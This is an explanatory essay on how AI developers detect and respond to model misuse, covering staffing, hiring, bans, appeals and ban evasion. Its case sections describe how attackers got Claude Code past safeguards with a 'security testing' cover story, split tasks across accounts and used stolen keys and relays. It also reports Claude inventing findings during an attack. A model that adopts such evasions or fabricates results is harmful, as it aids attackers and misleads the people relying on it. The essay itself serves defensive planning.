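# Building Incident-Response and Threat-Intelligence Capacity at AI Developers Before It Is Needed

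## What responding to misuse of an AI model involves

Misuse of an AI model means using it to cause harm or to break the developer's rules against harm. A company that runs its model as an online service, as Anthropic does with Claude and OpenAI with ChatGPT, can notice some misuse because every request passes through the company's computers under somebody's account. The company can read the activity, try to work out who is behind it, close the accounts and warn the people at risk.

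Responding to misuse draws on methods from two established fields, incident response and threat intelligence. Incident response means confirming, containing and investigating a harmful event, repairing the damage, and notifying those affected. Threat intelligence is organised knowledge of who is misusing a system, how, and why, which companies use to stop offenders and warn others. It outlasts individual incidents and builds up from case to case, so an investigator who recognises a server address or cover story can use what earlier investigations found.

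In a case of misuse, a customer uses the service to do harm while the service runs as designed. This differs from a break-in, where outsiders get into the developer's own systems and the developer has to repair its network. It also differs from a failure in which a model does harm that no user asked for, after which the developer has to change the model or the limits around it. People easily confuse these cases. At a December 2025 hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), a congressman asked whether hackers who had used Claude might still be hiding inside the program. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, had to explain that nobody had infiltrated Anthropic.

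When criminals work through somebody else's account, the customer can be a victim too. In one case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attackers stole a customer's API key, the code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense, and ran further attacks through it for about three weeks.

### The stages of a response

On a web page, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators divide their work into six stages: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

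Detection starts with a flag, an automatic or human signal that an account or conversation needs review. Many flags come from classifiers, automated systems that read requests or answers and flag or block those that look harmful. Others come from staff who enforce the usage rules, partner organisations and public sources. Outside tips can matter a great deal. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and hold remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences. Anthropic found those accounts through recent public reporting, then found more through private sharing partnerships. Developers therefore need classifiers already running on live traffic and staff available to handle tips when they arrive.

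Investigators then read the activity to establish what the user was doing and how. They can do this only if the developer has kept the conversations and has the right to look at them. They also need tools for searching a very large volume of text. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI reported that its own AI-powered tools allowed investigations to take days rather than weeks or months, but it published no comparison to support this estimate.

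Attribution, finding out who is behind the activity, is possible only where the evidence allows, and the answer is often partial. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts whose users wrote in Simplified Chinese, hid their location, and used terms typical of China's public security system. OpenAI banned the accounts even though it could not establish which institution the users worked for. Identity matters less for a ban, which needs proof of what the user did, than for deciding whom to warn. Analysts who attribute activity need to know the habits of particular hacking groups beforehand. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that technical sophistication, once a useful clue, no longer indicates who is behind an operation, since a lone hacker with a model can now sustain campaigns that used to take a skilled team.

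To disrupt an operation, the developer bans its accounts. An operator may hold dozens of accounts, and banning three of them mainly alerts the operator that somebody is watching. The enforcement staff therefore need a system that links related accounts before they start closing any.

Strengthening means turning the findings into better classifiers, rules and product safeguards, which is work for engineers and policy staff. An extortion case from the summer of 2025 suggests the limits of this work. One criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting Claude write and run software, against at least 17 organisations in a month, sometimes demanding ransoms of more than $500,000. The criminal's instructions to Claude included a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts, passed technical details to partners, and began developing a classifier for this type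 of activity. Weeks after the report on this case came out, a different group used the same tool with much the same cover story and got past the safeguards for a time.

Finally, the developer shares what it has learned with governments, partners and the public. Much of this information consists of indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the address of an attacking computer or the signature of a particular tool, that other organisations can use to check whether the same intruder has been in their systems. Someone at the developer has to know whom to contact, and the lawyers have to decide beforehand what can be shared.

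### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic judged that the group that reused the cover story was working for the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) is the main account of the attack. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. It had built a framework around Claude Code. After a human operator entered a target, Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The humans' role was mainly to approve each move to the next phase. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but the operators had to check its claims because it also invented findings,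 including passwords that did not work.

Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic detected the attack within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity. Asked why it had taken so long, he said the attackers had routed their traffic through a private network that hid its origin, split the attack into small tasks across many accounts so that each looked harmless on its own, and told Claude that the work was ethical security testing. Anthropic had several automated systems for detecting such activity, including classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which are short descriptions of patterns that security staff use to recognise malicious software. One of these systems prompted a human investigation in mid-September.

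The investigators took ten days to establish how far the operation reached. During that time, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its Threat Intelligence team used Claude heavily to work through the data. Anthropic has not published the exact day of detection or a log of the ten days, so outsiders cannot tell how long it took to ban the first account or warn the first victim. Those two intervals would be the best measure of how well the response worked.

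The activity went undetected for up to two weeks and the investigation took ten days, so the exposure may have lasted as much as three and a half weeks. In the sequences that Anthropic reconstructed, Claude needed one to four hours to go from scanning a target to working inside its network, and two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database. The operator's part took minutes. More of the exposure may well have come before the activity was flagged than after, which is a reason to spend at least as much on detection as on fast investigators.

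The rest of the response took longer. Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping an early-warning system for autonomous attacks, which Graham still described as a prototype in mid-December. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after detection. A day later, Anthropic corrected its web summary, which had said the attack made thousands of requests per second. The attack actually made thousands of requests in total at its peak, often several per second.

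One of outside experts' two complaints concerned attribution. CyberScoop's *China's ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports the evidence given by Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team. Klein said that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that the targets fitted the aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not disclose everything. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely watched American model over a private one, and wondered whether the group wanted to be seen. Office hours are weak evidence because anyone can keep them. The infrastructure would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic has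 not disclosed most of what it has.

The other complaint, which seems more serious in practice, was about sharing. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Toby Murray explained in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders elsewhere therefore could not find out whether the same intruder had reached them. Klein answered in CyberScoop that Anthropic had passed indicators privately to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements. An organisation that had no such agreement, and that Anthropic had not spotted as a target, got nothing it could use. Anthropic has since become more open, and its September 2026 report includes indicators for a Russian espionage case.

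### Where the practice came from

Responding to misuse of an AI model draws on the work of two older kinds of team. Corporate security teams were hunting state hackers long before chatbots existed. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Chinese hackers broke into Google in 2009, in a campaign against 25 companies, and that Google talked about it openly and rebuilt its defences from the ground up. Trust and safety teams at social media companies remove fraudsters, propagandists and other abusers. Google's framework for securing AI recommends monitoring a model's inputs and outputs for signs of misuse, and notes that this usually requires threat intelligence, trust and safety and counter-abuse teams to work together.

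OpenAI's first threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), came out on 14 February 2024. It describes how the company worked with Microsoft to cut off five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had been using OpenAI's models for translation, research, simple coding and drafting deceptive emails, and OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave them little beyond what ordinary tools already offered. Microsoft published its own findings the same day, and according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers’ use of AI models* (2024), the companies also set out principles for dealing with such users, such as blocking the accounts they create. In May, OpenAI reported on five covert influence operations and credited years of detailed reporting by social platforms and independent researchers with helping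 its work. Some of the networks, such as China's Spamouflage, were already known.

Such reports are now routine. OpenAI has issued at least three in 2026. Antoniuk (2026) describes the latest, an October report on Russian and Iranian propaganda, in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Anthropic's September report covers disruptions from December 2025 to August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Google's threat intelligence team tracks threats including malware that calls a language model while it runs. In July 2026 Microsoft published an analysis of a technique for infecting hotel guests' devices through the WiFi. Anthropic had caught a Russian group using Claude in operations that relied on the same technique.

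None of this measures how much misuse there is. Anthropic says it picks the most notable and novel cases, and a developer can report only the misuse it has detected.

### Models without accounts

All of the above depends on the model running on the developer's computers. Some developers release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. They cannot see the requests of people who run their own copies, and have no accounts to ban. They can still study other people's reports and train the next version differently, but they cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

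The effect also reaches companies that don't release their model weights. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, from which OpenAI inferred that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider effort employed at least hundreds of people and used locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. The refusal apparently didn't stop the campaign, but OpenAI learned a good deal from the account before banning it.

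In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) called the developers' reports a brief window into malicious use and predicted that within a year attackers would be running their own models, where developers could not see them. His prediction has come only partly true. State-linked operators were still using ChatGPT in the autumn of 2026, though no developer can count how many others have left.

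### What has to be in place

To carry out the stages above, a developer that runs its own service needs investigators. It needs account systems that can link an offender's accounts, close them and keep the offender from coming back. It also needs a legal basis for reading customers' conversations and for making referrals, in which the developer chooses to pass information about a user to the police or another authority without having been asked. Finally, it needs contacts in government and at other companies who will respond when called, and expertise in biology, because a specialist in hacking cannot tell whether a question about growing a virus comes from a student or from someone working on a weapon.

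Anthropic already had investigators, detection systems and sharing agreements with other labs when it detected the misuse in September 2025. Its response took ten days with that capacity in place. Those ten days don't include the lead time, which is the time from the decision to build something to the day it works. A dangerous capability, meaning an ability of a model that could materially help someone cause severe harm, can arrive with a single release. Which of the five parts could a developer still get at short notice after such a release, and which would it need to have already?

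## Recruiting and training the investigators

A developer cannot get a working team of investigators at short notice. Judging by surveys of ordinary security teams, a new hire can work alone about a year after the job is advertised. AI developers have published no such figures, but their job postings give a good idea of the kind of people they need.

### Who does the work

A reviewer is the first person to look at a flag. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026), the reviewer decides whether an account has broken the rules, records why, escalates anything new or severe, and tells the engineers where their detectors make mistakes. Anthropic wants applicants who know how attackers exploit software and have reviewed content or investigated abuse in large volumes. People tend to learn the first skill at security firms and the second at social media companies,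 so few applicants will have both.

Investigators take the cases that reviewers can't settle and look for offenders nobody has flagged. Anthropic's job listing *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator* describes a role that involves tracking hacking groups, identifying the signs that reveal their accounts, and writing intelligence reports. Applicants need SQL and Python to search very large datasets for evidence. A security clearance or experience with government agencies helps.

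An influence-operations analyst does similar work on propaganda, and has to connect what a user generated with what later appeared on social media. Anthropic favours people from large technology platforms or from government and military intelligence for its *Technical Influence Operations Threat Investigator* job, ideally fluent in Mandarin, Russian, Farsi or Arabic. OpenAI wants at least ten years' experience of tracking offenders for a comparable job, *Abuse Investigator (National Security)* (2026).

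The fraud analyst handles large-scale abuse. Anthropic's *Technical Scaled Abuse Threat Investigator* covers scams, mass account creation, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), so part of the job protects the company's commercial interests. Applicants need some data science, and a background in financial crime is useful.

People who assess the risk of violence come from more distant fields. OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator*, a post on violent attacks and terrorism, calls for at least 12 years of casework and suggests police work, psychology and social work as backgrounds. The company's legal department has its own specialist, who sets the thresholds for referrals to the police. *Violence Risk & Legal Response Lead* (2026) calls for 15 years' experience. OpenAI posted that job in April 2026, so it was still building up this function more than three years after it launched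 ChatGPT.

Detection engineers build the systems that produce the flags. One Anthropic job posting describes monitoring software that can act against an account automatically or refer it to an analyst. Anthropic has also sought an engineer to build data tools for the investigators. The on-call lead decides who responds to urgent cases at night. In Anthropic's posting for an *Incident Response Manager, Enforcement*, this person runs the rota, writes the instructions for people on duty, and brings together the lawyers, policy staff and press office when a case needs all of them.

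Job postings describe the candidates a company hopes for, who may differ from the people it hires. Most of these jobs require long experience in an older field and some knowledge of language models, which hardly anyone had used at work before 2022. A developer will often have to hire someone with one of these qualifications and train them in the other.

### How many people a developer needs

The size of the team depends mainly on how many flags come in and how long each takes. The figures in the following example are invented, and a developer would replace them with its own.

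Suppose the detection systems raise 400 flags a day and a reviewer spends nine minutes on each, for a total of 60 hours of review a day. After meetings, training and breaks, each reviewer has perhaps six hours a day for the queue, so ten must be on duty every day. Flags arrive seven days a week, but employees work five days a week for about 46 weeks a year, so the developer needs about 16 reviewers on staff (10 × 7/5 × 52/46). If one flag in 200 leads to a 12-hour investigation, investigators have 168 hours of casework a week. At 30 hours of casework each, and with the same allowance for leave, this requires about six investigators.

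Staffing one seat around the clock takes nearly five people, however few flags arrive. A week has 168 hours and an employee works 40 of them, so the seat needs 4.2 people before allowing for holidays. This makes night cover expensive for a small developer. Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise on-call duty, where someone stays reachable outside working hours. It costs much less than a staffed night shift, but the response starts only once that person has woken up and logged in.

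| Invented example | Ordinary day | Ten times the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 400 | 4,000 |
| Hours of review a day | 60 | 600 |
| Reviewers on duty each day | 10 | 100 |
| Reviewers on the payroll | about 16 | about 158 |
| Investigators on the payroll | about 6 | about 63 |
| Staff for one round-the-clock seat | 5 | 5 |

A tenfold rise in flags could follow the release of a much more capable model, or just a change in a classifier's sensitivity. No developer can hire 140 reviewers in a week. At the lowest salary Anthropic offers its cyber reviewers, $285,000 a year, 158 of them would cost about $45 million a year. If the original 16 keep working at the same pace, 3,600 flags go unread each day. After one week the backlog is 25,200 flags, which would take the team 63 days to clear even if no new ones came in, and a state hacking group could finish its work long before anyone opened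 its file.

The team could instead cut each review to 54 seconds, which is too short to read a long conversation, or let software close nine flags in ten. The second option is probably better, but software can close serious flags by mistake. If 40 of the 4,000 daily flags are serious and the software wrongly closes one in 20 of those, investigators will never see two serious cases a day. A developer can learn the software's real error rate only by having people recheck a sample of the closed flags, and it should do so before the surge.

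The staff a developer needs also depends on the cause of the surge. If a classifier has become too sensitive, most of the extra flags come from honest users, and the developer needs more reviewing but few extra investigators. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) reports that, in the London law firm's own testing, security professionals' routine work triggered the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. If the surge comes from more attackers, there is also more casework for investigators, who are harder to find than reviewers.

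### How long hiring and training take

The best available figures on hiring times come from corporate cybersecurity, the nearest profession. In a survey by ISACA (2025), an association of security and audit professionals, 38 percent of respondents said they needed three to six months to fill entry-level posts, and 39 percent said the same for more senior ones. Senior posts may take longer to fill. In SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), a survey of 947 managers and recruiters, 55 percent of senior hires took six months or more. Posts that require 15 years' experience, as OpenAI's violence-risk lead does, were the hardest to fill.

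AI developers' own postings offer only a rough check. Anthropic's *Product Manager, Safeguards (Cyber)* (2026) first appeared on 3 February and was still up on 27 August, almost seven months later. The posting for the cyber reviewer had been up for six weeks when Anthropic last updated it. Neither figure measures time to hire, since a company may fill several jobs from one posting or leave it up after finding someone. The update dates are weak evidence too, because Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) has the same update time as the cyber reviewer's posting, to the second, which suggests that somebody edited the whole batch at once.

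A new recruit then has to leave their old job. Two weeks' notice is customary in the United States, but in Britain, where OpenAI also offers its national security post, senior staff commonly owe up to three months.

New hires then need time to learn the job. ISC2 (2025), which certifies security professionals, surveyed 929 hiring managers in six countries. Fifty-six percent said an entry-level recruit needs four to nine months to handle tasks independently, and 45 percent said the same of junior staff, who are one level up.

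The stages add up to between seven and a half and 18 months for an entry-level recruit. ISC2 has no comparable figure for people with ten years' experience. They already know how to investigate but still have to learn the developer's products, data and rules, for which two or three months seems a reasonable guess. Hiring them takes six months or more, so the total is at least eight or nine months.

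These figures are based on managers' estimates. A leading AI developer might well hire faster, because it can offer salaries that few ordinary companies can match, but it also needs a rarer combination of skills, which slows hiring. I would plan on at least eight months for either kind of recruit.

Moving people from other departments avoids most of the hiring time. Retraining evidently works, since 46 percent of ISACA's respondents said that more than half of their security staff had come from outside the field. A developer can also keep outside firms on retainer, though their people would arrive without knowing the developer's systems.

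### What experienced analysts had to relearn

Even veteran investigators cannot rely on everything they know. The best evidence is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by three Anthropic staff. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, selecting accounts with enough detail to study. They extracted each user's methods from a written summary of the account and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

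Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. Security teams usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues instead added points for who the user appeared to be, how much the model contributed, and what harm followed or could have followed. Someone who built working malware but had no known victim would still score above zero. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

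The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Users asked for somewhat less help writing malware and phishing messages, and more help with work inside a network they had already entered, such as listing its accounts and extracting data automatically.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The selection of accounts could also have affected it, because the accounts are the best-documented cases. If investigators began writing fuller reports on dangerous users, the percentage would go up even if the attackers hadn't changed. Mishcon de Reya adds that the most capable attackers may deliberately avoid Anthropic's models. I think the direction of the change is believable, but I wouldn't use its exact size for planning.

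The most important finding for training is that the number of techniques an attacker uses is a weak guide to risk. Analysts used to judge attackers partly by this number, because each technique took time to learn and a wide range suggested a skilled and well-funded group. A model can now supply techniques that its user never learned. The typical user in this study employed 16, which Guru and colleagues say might have been the mark of a mature operation five years ago. The number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, so it accounts for about 7 percent of the variation. The user's apparent technical skill had a similar correlation, 0.28, after the researchers removed skill from the score to avoid comparing it with itself.

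The group behind the September 2025 espionage campaign, for example, scored 100, the maximum, with 30 techniques, though several low-risk users had more. The group stood out because its framework around Claude Code linked those techniques into one largely autonomous attack.

One technique, lateral movement (moving from one machine to others inside a network), did stand out. Only 54 of the 832 users had Claude help them with it, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. The comparison is partly circular, because Anthropic's scoring already gives such techniques a high weight, but analysts can still use it to decide where to look first.

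An analyst from a conventional security team has to learn to ask which tools the user has connected to the model, whether the output of one step feeds directly into the next, and how often a person steps in. Anthropic looks for familiarity with frameworks such as ATT&CK when it hires cyber investigators, but ATT&CK has no entries for this kind of autonomous operation. Anthropic has extended its classifiers to the techniques associated with high scores and is developing ways to detect multistep autonomous attacks.

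These lessons may also become outdated. Guru and colleagues expect work inside networks to become common among attackers, and it will then no longer distinguish the dangerous ones. Training therefore has to continue after the first year, but security teams have trouble fitting it into working hours, as Palmer (2026) reported in *Most Security Teams Struggle to Find Time for Training on New Threats*. In the SANS Institute survey, 60 percent named workload as the greatest barrier.

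### What AI does and what people still decide

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems use classifiers, reasoning models and lists of known harmful material to flag conversations that may involve violence. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange alongside what came before it and the user's behaviour over time. They dismiss the flag, act against the account or pass the case on for deeper investigation, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI keeps people at this stage because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying the user's intent, and a novelist may type much the same question as someone planning an attack.

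AI also helps with the investigations, as it did in the espionage case. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which presents ten cases from three months, calls AI "a force multiplier for our expert investigative teams". In one case, a network that was probably Chinese used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Pakistani activist. The investigators counted 220 generated comments and found 199 displayed under the matching TikTok video, which suggested that the network had written most of the visible reaction.

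Software can do that sort of counting, but other parts of the same case called for judgement. One user had told ChatGPT that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department. OpenAI reported the claim but said it had no independent evidence for it. The investigators also had to decide how much the campaign had achieved. They placed it at the low end of the third level on a six-level scale, and said they would lower the rating if the likes and views turned out to be fake as well.

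Both companies are trying to automate more. OpenAI will judge its *Technical Abuse Investigator* partly by how much more efficiently the hire helps colleagues work. Its *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* role includes building agentic workflows, in which an AI system carries out several steps of an investigation by itself. Anthropic wants its on-call lead to drive the automation that "lets a small team cover a growing surface area". The companies evidently expect software to absorb much of the growth in work, and they apparently still have plenty of manual work to automate.

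It is unclear how much time this saves, and OpenAI has not published the share of flags its software closes without human involvement. Among ordinary security teams, 49 percent told the SANS Institute that AI had reduced the time they spend on manual analysis, but only 16 percent had cut staff. A developer deciding how large its team should be should count only the savings it has measured itself.

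Relying on these tools is also risky because they can invent findings. Claude did this when the spies used it in 2025, and a model used by an investigator could just as easily invent a link between two accounts. The developer might then ban an innocent customer or, worse, report one. Someone needs to check the underlying records before the developer does either.

### Keeping the team

The work is hard on people. Anthropic and OpenAI warn applicants about violent and disturbing material and about urgent cases outside working hours. Security staff in general are already under strain. Sixty-one percent of the organisations in the SANS Institute survey reported more stress in their teams over the past two years, most often because of workload and understaffing. In ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* (2025), which covers more than 3,800 professionals, 66 percent called their role more stressful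 than five years earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Have Unfilled Cybersecurity Positions* reports that half of the organisations in the ISACA survey had trouble keeping staff. *‘Idealistic but passive’ boards putting firms at greater risk of cyber attack* (Shepherd, November 2026) reported the same problem.

Resignations hurt a small team quickly. If two of the five people who cover a round-the-clock post leave, the other three must each work 56 hours a week, with no holidays, for the months it takes to replace their colleagues. Some of them will probably leave too. Employing a sixth person costs less than rebuilding the team, even though the extra salary may seem wasteful in a quiet month.

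Job cuts attributed to AI could eventually leave too few experienced investigators. Among organisations where AI had changed roles, 32 percent told the SANS Institute that they had reduced the number of security analysts, 26 percent threat intelligence analysts and 22 percent incident responders. Many senior investigators learned their trade in those jobs. James Lyne, who runs the institute, warned that without enough beginners there will be no experts later.

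It is harder to prove that understaffing has slowed a response. In the same survey, 47 percent of organisations said that skills shortages slowed their incident response, and 27 percent blamed such shortages for a breach. Those are the respondents' own explanations, and the SANS Institute has an interest in the answer because it sells training. An outsider trying to show the same effect at an AI developer would need to know how many people were on duty and when each step took place, but the developer can check its own records. Anthropic expects its on-call lead to report regularly on the volume of incoming cases, response times and staffing needs. If responses get slower as the number of flags per reviewer rises, the team is already too small, and the additional people it needs will not be ready for most of a year.

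## Building the systems that ban accounts and keep offenders out

A developer can close an account in seconds, but it needs systems built beforehand to keep the owner from coming back. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day. That is too many for people to handle by hand, so software must make most of the decisions.

### The steps of a ban

Bans depend on logs of what each account asked and what the model answered. OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days when a company uses its models through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has required 30 days of storage for its most capable models since 9 June 2026, because some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations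 of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic's staff can read the stored text only through a controlled route, such as after an automatic flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

The developer then has to work out which accounts belong together. It can compare payment details, devices, network addresses and behaviour. A single match is weak evidence, since a whole university may share a network address and a family may share a card, but several matches are much stronger evidence. Behaviour can be especially revealing because anyone who runs thousands of accounts has to automate them. In a campaign that Anthropic traced to the Chinese company Alibaba, the operators' software inserted the same instruction into each request.

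Before the accounts close, the system should record which rule the user broke, the evidence, the linked accounts and who or what made the decision. Staff need this record to handle appeals, and lawyers need it if the police later ask about the user. For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets a limit of two years for flagged conversations and seven years for the scores that classifiers gave them. After two years, Anthropic may therefore still know that it flagged a user but be unable to read the conversation.

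A ban has to cover the website, the apps, the coding tools, the API keys and the versions of the model that cloud companies sell. TechInformed reports that fraudulent networks already spread their accounts across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms, so that when one account is closed, another immediately takes over. Accounts on the cloud platforms are the hardest to ban. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that on Amazon's Bedrock service and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company processes the customer's data, and any logs stay in its systems. Anthropic therefore depends on Amazon or Google for some of the evidence, and probably for closing the customer's account too. A developer's contract with a cloud company should specify who searches the logs, who closes the account and how quickly.

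After the ban, the developer has to watch for ban evasion, where a banned user returns through a new account, a false identity or an intermediary. It does this by comparing new accounts with its records of closed ones. Even one person can get past such comparisons, as when the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first.

Banned users also need a notice and a way to appeal. Anthropic lets banned consumer users log in to fill out an appeal form, delete the account or export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on what they did. If Anthropic has put a whole organisation on hold, members in good standing can request a review from the same screen.

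### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic (2025) published ban figures for the second half of 2024 and has updated them every six months since. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that the developer grants.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Appeals granted | Overturn rate | Appeals granted per 10,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | about 4% | 14 |
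| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | about 3% | 14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | about 3% | 12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | about 11% | 37 |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while granted appeals rose 25-fold. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's systems began to catch more innocent people, perhaps because the company made them stricter.

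Part of the jump may come from a change in what Anthropic counts. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans for breaking its Usage Policy, the rules against harmful use. In its next report, Anthropic (2026) added violations of its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which lists the countries where people may use Claude. A broader count could include many people who did nothing harmful but were, or seemed to be, in an unsupported country. But the new wording already applied to the second half of 2025, when the count was still only 1.45 million, so it can't explain the jump by itself. The networks of fake accounts that Anthropic has publicly described don't explain it either, because they total tens of thousands of accounts, well under 1 percent of all bans. Anthropic doesn't publish how many accounts people open, so a surge in sign-ups, honest or fraudulent,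 remains a possible explanation.

The overturn rate also depends on who appeals. Suppose 1,000 banned users appeal and 30 of them are innocent. If reviewers judge every case correctly, the overturn rate is 3 percent. If half of the guilty users don't appeal, 30 of 515 appeals succeed and the rate rises to about 5.8 percent, even though the number of wrongful bans is the same. The rate also leaves out innocent people who never appeal, such as someone who tried a free account once and didn't mind losing it.

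Anthropic may not have decided all 398,000 appeals by the end of June. If a quarter were still pending, the overturn rate among decided appeals would be 14 percent. More lenient reviewers would also raise that rate.

Anthropic reversed far more bans than before, even relative to the number it issued, but outsiders can't tell from this what share of its bans were wrong. To find out, a developer would need experienced staff to re-examine a random sample of all its bans, including those nobody appealed.

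Appeals also take a lot of work. Anthropic received about 2,200 a day in early 2026. At the pace assumed in the hypothetical staffing example above, handling them would take 55 people working every day, which would mean employing about 87.

### How offenders get back in

Anthropic attributes the largest networks it has described to Chinese AI companies that used Claude for distillation. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. All three companies appear again in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, but it has published only part of the evidence.

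The Alibaba campaign was the largest that Anthropic had measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The operators had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the companies were apparently using the same suppliers. At its peak, the campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 exchanges per account each day, which a heavy user of a coding tool might also reach.

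Moonshot's traffic would have been even harder to spot by volume. In one ten-day period, the company passed Claude almost 300,000 requests from its own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. It used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Spread evenly, the requests come to fewer than six per account per day. The network probably carried other traffic too, but a cap on each account's use would have done little to stop it.

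Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them all at the same time. In the Alibaba case, this could have meant delaying the first ban until investigators had found the second pool. Waiting lets the offender keep using the model. With distillation, another week means more copied answers, which a developer may accept to find the whole network. If somebody is using the model to break into a hospital's systems, the developer should immediately ban the accounts it knows about, even though this warns the operator.

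Stolen API keys get around account checks because the account belongs to an honest customer. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The month-long campaign used only stolen keys, and the activist's requests were mixed in with legitimate ones. Banning those accounts would have punished the keys' owners. In such cases, the developer instead has to cancel the key, warn the customer and look for other stolen keys the attacker is using. To notice the theft, it has to know what the customer's normal traffic looks like.

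A reseller relay is a service that passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls, which hides who the customers are. One account that Anthropic investigated was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A ban interrupts all of them, but the developer may never learn their names, and they can buy access elsewhere. Relay operators also recover quickly, and one who served virologists was back within days of a ban in May 2026.

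Some relays save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts for distillation. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need its own account, so the developer can't ban it.

### Customers whose requests the developer does not keep

Banks, hospitals and law firms often have to keep their clients' information away from outsiders. Developers offer them zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep the content of a customer's requests and answers. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years even under this arrangement. But if an attacker splits a job into pieces that look harmless enough to avoid being flagged, as the spies did in September 2025, investigators will have no stored requests from which to reconstruct it.

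This is why Anthropic stopped offering zero retention as standard for its most capable models in June 2026. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult. The company consulted more than 100 of them and announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the logs in cloud storage they control, while Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials. These systems send any flags to the customer's own staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the content.

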